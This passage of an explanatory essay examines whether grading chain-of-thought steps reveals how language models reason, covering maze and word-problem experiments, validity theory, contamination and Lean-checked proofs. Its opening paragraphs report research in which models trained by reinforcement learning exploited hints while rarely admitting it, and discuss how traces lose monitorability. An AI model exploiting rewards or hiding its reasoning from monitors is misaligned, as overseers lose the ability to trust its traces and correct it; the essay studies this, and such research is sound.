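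A trace can become less informative even if it is not graded. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Young summarises, reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints, but the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other ways traces can become less informative. One is that the same model writes both the trace and the graded output, so training on the output can also change the trace.

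Training aimed directly at faithfulness has had modest results. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own correct answers to MATH problems, and its unfaithfulness score rose from 0.173 to 0.198. With an added objective meant to promote faithfulness, the score was 0.197. When they also removed steps that did not lead to the answer, it was 0.183, still slightly above the original score.

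It is safer for developers who train on step grades to grade the written solution and leave the trace ungraded. They also need a measure of the model's behaviour that doesn't depend on the trace, such as a record of which shortcuts the model took, and they should keep that measure out of training. If a grader flags fewer steps after training but the independent measure hasn't improved, the model has probably learned to write differently without learning to reason better.

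## Whether steps help because of what they say

Models often answer more accurately when they write before answering. They may be using the partial results they have written down. But each extra token also gives the network another pass of computation, whatever the token is, and extra text might help simply by making the prompt more like the examples the model learned from. If the content of the steps explains the gain, grading them checks something that produced the answer. Otherwise, the steps could be wrong without making the answer less accurate, and grading them would reveal little about how the model reached it.

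### Measuring the gain

Researchers usually measure the gain from step-by-step reasoning by comparing a model's accuracy when asked to reason step by step with its accuracy when asked for the answer alone. The comparison is flawed if the model writes out its reasoning both times. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that nothing prevented this in 16 of 20 published comparisons.

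The researchers tested 29 open models with two kinds of direct answer. For a "requested" answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working. For a "forced" answer, they wrote the opening of the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. On average, 43% of the requested answers to GSM8K problems ran past 16 tokens. Judging from a sample, about 63% of those long answers contained a reasoning step.

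With its reasoning mode off, Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model they tested, gained 16.0 points on MATH problems from reasoning step by step over forced answers, but only 2.7 points over requested answers. It had given long answers to 79% of the requests. If long answers are as accurate as step-by-step ones, and short answers are as accurate as forced ones, the comparison with requested answers would show only 21% of the 16-point gain, or about 3.4 points.

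In about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline also changed which model gained more. A small measured gain is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't need written steps. Forcing an answer by starting a model's reply and cutting it short can itself change how the model answers. Spontaneous reasoning was less likely to affect Cobbe and colleagues' early comparison on GSM8K, because they had trained the model to answer directly.

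Some evidence suggests that the content of reasoning steps matters more than their length. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired shorter and longer responses that followed the same plan. For most reasoning models, the longer response was no more accurate. Where longer responses did better, their extra text more often contained checks, such as substituting the answer back into the problem, while restating and elaborating made no difference. In a separate experiment with rewritten traces, wordier versions helped slightly, but filler of the same length did not. Because both responses in a pair contained the same plan, the paired comparison can't show how much the plan itself helped.

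Wording and order may matter less. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that removing all ordinary language from reasoning written by leading models lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Accuracy was still 83% when the remaining lines were also put in arbitrary order. A grader needs the order to judge whether one step follows from another, but the model reading the lines could apparently answer most questions without it. The lines may already have contained the answer, though, in which case the model only had to find it.

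### Search traces that a program can check

To test the role of content more directly, researchers need traces whose validity they can check without relying on judgment. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025, revised 2026), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small models to find paths through mazes. Each maze is a 30-by-30 grid in which some squares are walls. The model has to write a plan, a series of moves that reaches the goal without entering a wall.

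Before the plan, the model writes a trace in the style of A\*, a standard search method. A\* keeps a list of open squares, which it has found but not yet explored, and scores each one by

f = g + h,

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. It repeatedly closes the open square with the lowest score and adds that square's free neighbours to the list, until it closes the goal. Suppose the start is at (2, 3) and the goal at (4, 3). The square at (3, 3) is one move from each, so its score is 2. The square at (2, 2) is one move from the start and three from the goal, so its score is 4, and A\* explores (3, 3) first.

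Each line of a trace records the opening or closing of one square. A program can replay these lines and reject a trace that enters a wall, closes a square it never opened, stops before the goal or doesn't match the plan that follows it.

The models had about 380 million parameters, which started at random values, so everything they learned about mazes came from this training. The researchers trained one model on mazes without loops and another on mazes with randomly placed walls, then tested each on five kinds of maze, including kinds it had not been trained on.

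A correct plan usually followed a valid trace on familiar mazes, but not on every unfamiliar kind. In an earlier version of the study, with 50,000 loop-free training mazes, 95.2% of the correct plans on familiar mazes had a valid trace, compared with 82.1% on mazes with long corridors and 4.0% on cave-like mazes. The model solved only 2.5% of the 1,000 cave-like mazes, so the 4.0% figure is based on about 25 plans.

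Valmeekam and colleagues then trained models on swapped traces, pairing each maze and its correct plan with the trace from a different maze. A model trained this way reached 83.3% accuracy, even though none of the traces it produced were valid. A model trained on correct traces reached 79.9%. The gap was larger on mazes with random walls, with 89.1% for swapped traces and 56.2% for correct ones. A second training run gave 86.8% and 64.9%.

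In the earlier version of the study, a model trained only on plans solved 35.1% of familiar mazes, compared with 50.1% for one trained with correct traces and 51.6% for one trained with swapped traces. Traces about the wrong maze therefore helped about as much as correct ones in this setting.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct plans did not reliably improve the traces either. It raised the random-wall model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid traces among its correct plans fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, valid traces rose slightly, from 42.6% to 47.8% of all responses across the five test sets.

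### What a valid trace predicts

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the validity of a trace doesn't reliably predict whether the solution is correct. But a useful predictor need not be perfect, and their main figures start from correct plans and ask how many had valid traces. Someone reading a trace needs to know the reverse, which is how often the plan is correct after a valid trace and after an invalid one. Combining the five test sets in the paper's tables gives these rates:

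| Model | Correct plans after a valid trace | Correct plans after an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on loop-free mazes | 98% | 3% |
| Trained on random-wall mazes | 97% | 10% |
| Random-wall model after reinforcement learning | 99% | 53% |

Before reinforcement learning, the validity of the trace was an excellent predictor of whether the plan was correct. Afterwards, a valid trace still meant the plan was almost certainly correct, but an invalid trace was no longer much evidence that the plan was wrong.

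The checker's rules account for part of this. Because it rejects any trace that doesn't match the plan, a trace that passes nearly guarantees a correct plan. Such mismatches made up 8.2% of the loop-free model's responses and 6.7% of the random-wall model's. If all of them counted as valid traces and all of their plans were wrong, the 98% and 97% would still be about 82% and 83%. Around a third of the responses also contained traces that the program couldn't parse, and unsurprisingly, few of these led to a correct plan. Combining familiar and unfamiliar mazes also exaggerates the contrast, because both traces and plans tend to fail on the unfamiliar ones.

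The checker also makes the traces look worse because it counts a whole trace as invalid if a single operation is wrong. If a model got 99.95% of operations right and its errors were independent, only about 61% of its traces with 1,000 operations would be valid. Some of the invalid traces could therefore be mostly sound.

### When the right steps matter

Training on swapped traces works, so a model can learn to do without relevant steps, but a model trained on relevant steps may still use them. A model trained only on traces from the wrong maze has to get its plan from the maze itself, because the traces are useless. To find out whether a model trained on relevant traces uses them, researchers would have to test that model, for example by inserting a mistake in its trace.

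A follow-up study with some of the same researchers found a task where what the steps say clearly matters. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial word problems. In one, the model must work out how many organs there are in a salt marsh, given the number of manatees in the marsh and the number of each organ in a manatee. A program can identify which quantities each step should use. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning each result is the remainder after division by 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16.

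The training problems took up to 15 operations, and the researchers also tested longer ones. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
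| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

Most of the problems behind the 81.7% for swapped traces were short, which makes the score look more like the maze result than it is. The model trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only a fifth of those with 15. It also did worse than the model trained without traces, so irrelevant text gave it no advantage. Correct traces, however, made a large difference on long problems.

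Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ because unfamiliar mazes have a different layout on a grid of the same size, while longer word problems require more calculations in sequence. The longer problems therefore depend more on written partial results, which have to be relevant.

The scrambled traces show that content can be useful without being valid. The researchers scrambled the tokens in only the first part of each trace. Models trained on these traces learned to write scrambled openings, so none of their traces passed the checker. Yet with 10% of the sentences scrambled, accuracy was as good as with correct traces. Most of each trace was still readable, and the scrambled part kept its names and values. The traces therefore contained much more relevant information than a validity score of 0% suggests.

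This study also tests more cleanly whether validity predicts accuracy, because it reports results for problems of equal length. On problems with 23 operations, the model trained on correct traces was right 94% of the time after a valid trace and 32% of the time after an invalid one. Validity did predict accuracy, but 31.6% of the right answers still followed an invalid trace.

Many of those invalid traces contained an error that did not affect the answer. Of the 750 right answers with invalid traces, 234 had a step that used the wrong quantity but got the same value. In the manatee problem, for example, the number of manatees and the number of salivary glands are both 21, so using one in place of the other gives the same result. In another 119 cases, the model later multiplied a wrong value by zero. Both kinds of error produce false positives, but they don't suggest that the model ignored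 its steps. Another 352 traces could not be parsed, and it is less clear where their right answers came from.

### A larger model and a different task

Valmeekam and colleagues partly repeated their maze experiment with Qwen3-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 loop-free mazes with traces written in structured English.

| Fine-tuning | Familiar mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes | Random-wall mazes |
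|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Plans only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

They describe these results as preliminary and emphasise that training on swapped traces greatly improved on the original model, but so did training on plans alone. The model trained on swapped traces did slightly worse than the plans-only model on familiar mazes, much worse on cave-like ones and better only on random-wall mazes, where both models failed almost completely. The benefit that small models got from irrelevant traces therefore mostly disappeared in these results.

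Correct traces did help on mazes with long corridors, where every correct plan also had a valid trace, but training on plans alone worked better on cave-like mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that Qwen may already have learned to solve mazes and only needed to learn the answer format, in which case any trace would add little.

The same group also studied question answering in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025). Each question comes with a text. One text lists a man's jobs, and the question asks who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. In a correct trace, the relation between the two jobs is "during", and the quoted fact is that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. In an incorrect trace, the relation is wrong and the quoted fact is about a different job, but the training example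 still ends with the right answer.

| Questions | Model | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (overlapping events) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
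| bAbI (short stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Correct traces are clearly not always better training material than incorrect ones. But in five of the seven comparisons, the model trained without traces beat the one trained on correct traces, so those five can't show why steps help. In the one comparison with a large gain, Qwen on MARCO, correct traces did better than incorrect ones.

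The incorrect traces were also less wrong than intended. On CoTemp, the two smaller models trained on them still picked out the relevant fact 57% and 74% of the time. On MARCO, they did so more often than the models trained on correct traces.

### The case against reading traces as thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on these experiments to argue that researchers should stop describing traces as "reasoning" or "thinking". Their argument has five main premises:

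1. A trace can sound human without working like human thought. When a model writes "aha", that doesn't show it has had a sudden insight.
2. Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which doesn't require the steps to be valid.
3. When programs can check the traces, right answers often follow invalid ones, and training on irrelevant traces can work as well as training on correct ones.
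4. A long trace doesn't necessarily mean that a problem was hard.
5. Traces make people trust wrong answers more.

They conclude that people should base their trust on checking the solution, not on whether the trace looks sensible. They argue that traces need not be meaningful, though they can be, and that any meaning a reader finds may be an accident of the training data. They speculate that a trace instead works as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can understand it.

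The point about human-sounding language is well founded, and it fits the evidence that traces can omit what influenced an answer. The point about rewards is weaker, because if valid steps help a model reach right answers, rewarding those answers will indirectly favour valid steps. The maze experiments show only that this doesn't always happen.

The evidence from checkable traces is mixed. Swapped traces worked well for small models on mazes, but they were no better than having no trace on long word problems and mostly no better than plans alone for the 8-billion-parameter model. Kambhampati and colleagues also report that maze models did worse when trained on a mix of correct and swapped traces than when trained on either kind alone. They take this as a sign that a consistent pattern matters more than meaning. It could also mean that a model has trouble learning when to rely on its trace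 if the trace is only sometimes relevant.

There is good evidence that trace length is an unreliable measure of effort. On familiar mazes, the length of a model's traces had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of A\* searches, but on random-wall mazes the correlation was 0.02. When researchers gave the same model 100 trivial grids with nothing between the start and the goal, it solved only five and often wrote extremely long traces. These results are a reason not to use length to measure difficulty, but they don't show whether the content of a trace is useful.

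Traces can lead people to trust wrong answers regardless of how the traces work. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who could not check the answers themselves were more likely to accept an answer, including a wrong one, when they saw a trace or a summary. Making traces readable can't solve this problem, and readable traces may not be the most useful to the model. In the study by Bhambri and colleagues, training on DeepSeek-R1's long traces usually gave the highest accuracy on CoTemp, but readers found those traces the hardest to follow.

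When a solution is easy to check, as with a path through a maze, checking it is clearly better than relying on the trace. Checking is harder when nobody has an answer key or a reliable checker. A trace can still be useful evidence then, if researchers have measured how often valid and invalid traces lead to right answers on similar problems. What happened to the maze model under reinforcement learning suggests that they need to repeat this measurement after further training.

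The position also covers less than its title might suggest, because it concerns the raw text a model writes before its answer, not later explanations or summaries. Kambhampati and colleagues also exclude tool calls, such as a request to run a program, because the tool must be able to process them and they can have effects the model can't undo. A written solution likewise has to make sense to its reader, and checking a proof means checking its steps, so their advice is compatible with grading proofs line by line.

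## What a step score supports about reasoning ability

Suppose a model answers 100 competition problems, a grader checks every line, and 80 of the solutions pass. The developer then announces that the model reasons correctly 80% of the time. This conclusion goes well beyond the grader's marks, and a reader who accepts it must also accept a series of other claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
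| The grader judged every step valid in 80 of the 100 solutions | The labels and the rules behind them |
| Every step in those 80 solutions was valid | The grader's rates of missed errors and false alarms on similar solutions, or a proof checker |
| The model would do as well on new problems of the same kind | Enough problems, typical of their kind, that the model has not trained on |
| The model can construct sound arguments in general | Results on different kinds of problem in different subjects |
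| The model works by the process it writes down | Experiments that change the trace or the question |

Grading errors and sampling can both make a score of 80% inaccurate. If a grader passes 80 of 100 solutions, but catches only 60% of flawed solutions and accepts 98% of sound ones, then only about 69 of the solutions are sound. Even if every verdict is right, a random sample of 100 problems leaves a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

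Whether a model follows its written steps is a separate question from whether it reasons well in general. A model might follow its steps exactly on tank problems and fail at everything else, while another might write sound arguments in every subject but reach them in ways its text doesn't show.

### Validity as an argument

The concept of construct validity comes from psychological testing, where researchers want to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of it.

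The psychologist Denny Borsboom argues that a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and differences in that ability cause differences in scores. This is hard to show for language models because researchers who study their internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition.

Samuel Messick proposed the inferential account, and Michael Kane later refined it. Both ask whether evidence and assumptions support a particular interpretation or use of a score, so the same score can support one use and not another. A score of 80% might justify having a model draft proofs for a mathematician to check, but not publishing them unchecked. The table above sets out an argument of this kind.

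Freiesleben objects that the inferential account gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. He prefers the older account of Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who defined an ability by its expected relations to tasks and to other abilities. In a leading theory of human abilities, for example, reasoning covers tasks such as continuing sequences, drawing logical conclusions and planning. People who reason well also tend to have good working memory. Freiesleben suggests starting from this theory, testing models on each task separately, and checking whether their scores are related as expected.

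By this standard, a set of competition problems covers only part of reasoning, however carefully the steps are graded. The theory was also developed for humans and may not fit models well. Some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which could mean the tests are poor or the theory doesn't apply to models.

Correlations between tests are also harder to interpret for models than for people. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so two scores can rise together even if the tests measure different abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that statistical models borrowed from psychology often extracted an "ability" that mostly tracked model size. The methods computer scientists use to predict scores from model size ignore measurement error.

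Kearns combined the two approaches by assuming that a model's size affects its abilities and that its abilities affect its scores, with an allowance for error. The combined approach predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the size-based one. Kearns used ordinary benchmark scores, but the warning also applies to step scores. A correlation between a step score and scores on other reasoning tests is weak evidence of a shared ability unless researchers account for model size.

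Many benchmark makers don't offer a validity argument. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

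Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of solving school mathematics problems, but want more explanation when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. The benchmark's makers attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logic. Step labels could help separate the two if they recorded the reason for each mistake. In response C to the tank problem, for instance, taking 25% of the original 120 litres may reflect a misreading of "the rest" rather than a failure of logic.

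### Traces and thinking aloud

Psychologists can also learn what a test measures by asking people to think aloud as they take it. If people solve an algebra question by trying each answer option, the question doesn't require much algebra.

Experts have studied reasoning traces much as they would transcripts of people thinking aloud. The research organisation Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to analyse 29 raw traces from o3-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, on problems from FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. Thirteen of the traces reached the right answer. Epoch AI concluded that the model relied on extremely broad knowledge but did more than repeat what it had memorised.

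The comparison with human testing is imperfect, partly because people can think without speaking. Think-aloud research assumes that speaking doesn't change their thinking much, whereas a model's trace is part of its computation. That doesn't necessarily make a trace better evidence than speech, because the maze experiments showed that a model need not use the words the way a reader would.

Psychologists can also draw on other knowledge of how people think. When a person says "let me check that", a listener has good reason to expect a check. A model may have learned the phrase from human writing, so a reader has to look at what follows to see whether the model checks anything.

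A researcher can change one line of a trace and run the same model from that point hundreds of times. Models are easier to study than people in this respect, because a person would remember the earlier attempts.

### Reasoning as search

Nwadike and colleagues argue that researchers should judge reasoning by the validity and faithfulness of written traces. They define reasoning as a search for a connection between the concepts in a question and the concepts in its answer, by way of intermediate concepts. Formally, a solver given question x moves through a series of states,

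sₜ = fₜ(sₜ₋₁),

and stops at the first state that passes a test, H(x, sₜ) = 1. Here, fₜ is the operation the solver chooses at step t. Taking several steps isn't enough to make this a search. The solver must also choose each operation, and decide when to stop, on the basis of the states it has reached.

They distinguish reasoning from two other ways of getting a right answer:

| | Definition | Example |
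|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Reproducing text almost word for word | Recalling that "appeal to ignorance" is the name for treating a lack of evidence as proof |
| Comprehension | Using learned associations that survive rewording | Choosing "populated areas" as the place to go to be where the people are |
| Reasoning | Searching through intermediate steps | Finding the flaw in a study that credits an education programme with children's later success, when many of the children had also had other schooling |

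Nwadike and colleagues also propose levels of evidence for claims about reasoning:

- **Level 0** reports only final answers, which is evidence of performance on the task.
- **Level 1** also provides traces, but nobody tests them.
- **Level 2** tests the traces and reports both the share of valid steps and the share of solutions in which every step is valid.

They recommend two further measures where possible. To measure faithfulness, a researcher makes several targeted changes to a trace and calculates the fraction that alter the answer as expected. If the researcher changes three lines of response A, one at a time, and the answer changes as expected in two cases, the score is 2/3.

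The other measure is meant to show whether a model adapts its effort to the problem. The researcher limits the number of tokens the model can write and averages its accuracy across several limits. With accuracies of 20%, 60% and 80% at limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, the score is about 53%. But a model that had memorised every answer would score 100%, so a high score doesn't show that a model is searching.

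The levels help guard against exaggerated claims, since most published "reasoning" scores are at Level 0. But they rank only evidence about process. A Level 0 test with thousands of new problems could show more about whether a model has a general method than a Level 2 test with problems the model has already seen. Nwadike and colleagues recommend generating new problems, but the levels don't reflect whether a test uses them.

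### Reasoning that nobody writes down

The definition allows for internal reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose loss of speech reduced other people's access to his reasoning but not his ability to reason. They prefer written traces mainly because outsiders can rarely examine a model's internal states.

A model can do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing it down, but GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics suggest that this limit may already be fairly high.

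The levels therefore describe how much evidence of reasoning a response gives, not how well the model reasons. A model that gives only the answer "60", as in response E, is at Level 0 even if it worked through every step internally.

The definition seems to exclude some sound written reasoning. Suppose a solver has learned that every tank problem with two removals takes the same four operations, and it carries them out in order and stops. This isn't a search, because neither the operations nor the stopping point depends on the intermediate results, yet each line follows from the one before. Nwadike and colleagues quote Descartes in support of their definition, but his account of deduction requires only that a conclusion follow necessarily from what is already known.

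Step grading fits Descartes's account better than theirs. It can show that response A is a valid argument, but not whether the model searched for that argument. Kambhampati and colleagues would rely on checking the solution, while Nwadike and colleagues also want researchers to measure faithfulness and train models to improve it.

### When the model has seen the solution

Step grading can't detect whether a model has memorised a published solution. The reference solutions for GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021, so a model may have trained on the same steps that a grader later checks. A memorised solution is as valid as the original, and it may even score higher than a sound solution the model worked out itself if the grader rewards similarity to the reference.

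Nwadike and colleagues distinguish training on the test itself from a milder form of contamination, training on many similar problems. A model that has trained on three GSM8K-style questions may need to reason to answer a fourth, but after 10,000 it may only need to continue a familiar pattern.

If the test problems were in the training data, a high score is poor evidence that the model can solve new problems of the same kind. If the training data contained only similar problems, the model may really do well on new ones, just as a student does after a lot of practice, but its score is weaker evidence that it can construct sound arguments for unfamiliar problems.

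A benchmark can also become less useful even if its test data never leaks. Bean and colleagues point out that developers keep the techniques that improve scores on a popular test, so their methods gradually become fitted to it.

Researchers can reduce these problems by keeping some questions private, writing new ones or altering old ones. The tank problem shows what different alterations test:

| Version | Right answer | What a correct, valid solution helps rule out |
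|---|---|---|
| Original: remove a third of 120 litres, then 25% of the rest | 60 | Little, if the model has seen the solution |
| Start with 180 litres | 90 | Repeating the original numbers |
| Take 25% of the original amount, not of the rest | 50 | Repeating the original sequence of operations |
| Give the final amount, 60, and ask for the starting amount | 120 | Working only in the familiar direction |

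*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 benchmark, replaces fixed GSM8K questions with many controlled variants. According to Bean and colleagues, models did significantly worse on a new set of questions similar to GSM8K, probably because of contamination.

A lower score on altered problems can have causes other than memorisation. The numbers in AIME problems, for example, are suited to working without a calculator, so replacing them with larger ones would make the arithmetic harder. Researchers can check for this by testing the same arithmetic separately.

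Some researchers choose tasks where familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages to several models without examples. The models' outputs generally moved in the direction the rules required, and a few matched difficult translation keys exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models can follow the meaning of an instruction even when superficial patterns favor a different answer, but don't claim to have shown a general ability to reason.

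### Machine-checked proofs of open problems

An open problem is a stronger test because it has no known solution for a model to copy, but researchers still have to confirm that the problem is open. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts that OpenAI claimed in October 2025 that a model had solved ten problems from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print.

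The October 2026 proof of the local smoothing conjecture is much stronger evidence of reasoning ability. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a version in Lean the next day. The key idea was a newly constructed differential equation.

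Lean checked every step of the formal proof, so nobody has to estimate how many errors a grader missed. The model also couldn't have copied a published proof of the full result. These facts show that it can produce a long, sound argument for a previously unsolved problem.

The theorem stated in Lean may be narrower than the claims in the accompanying papers. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere has the standard smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that claim.

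A model may also use existing ideas to solve a problem that has no published solution. In September 2026, OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down by giving an infinite speed. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of tackling the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague had used on a related one. OpenAI denied this. Human mathematicians also build on one another's methods, so borrowing wouldn't show that the model can't reason, but it would affect how much credit the model deserves for the discovery.

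A single proof also doesn't show how often a model succeeds. OpenAI's release of 6 October gives a better idea. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release contained results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given its model, or roughly 9%. Of the 372, about 63% were full solutions and 42% had a complete proof in Lean, so the model produced complete Lean proofs for about 4% of all the problems attempted. These rates are a poor guide to how the model would do on ordinary problems, because open problems are exceptionally hard.

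By the time Leech and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Mistakes like these don't disprove an ability to reason, since experts make them too. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while translating a famous classification theorem into formal language.

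The October results cover most broad areas of mathematics, so they support a claim about mathematical argument in general. They are weaker evidence about law or medicine, where people often argue from uncertain facts and no program can check every inference.

A proof's value as evidence also depends on what system produced it. According to Quanta Magazine, the Navier–Stokes result came from 10,000 agents directed by mathematicians. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a single agent produced almost every result in the October release from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what one model can do without a team of agents.

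None of these proofs shows how the model found its argument. A finished proof can contain a new differential equation without showing whether the model adapted it from a related problem or tried hundreds of alternatives first. For the October release, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions only 10 summaries of the model's reasoning. Without the raw traces and access to the model, outside researchers can't change a step and see whether the model still finds the proof.
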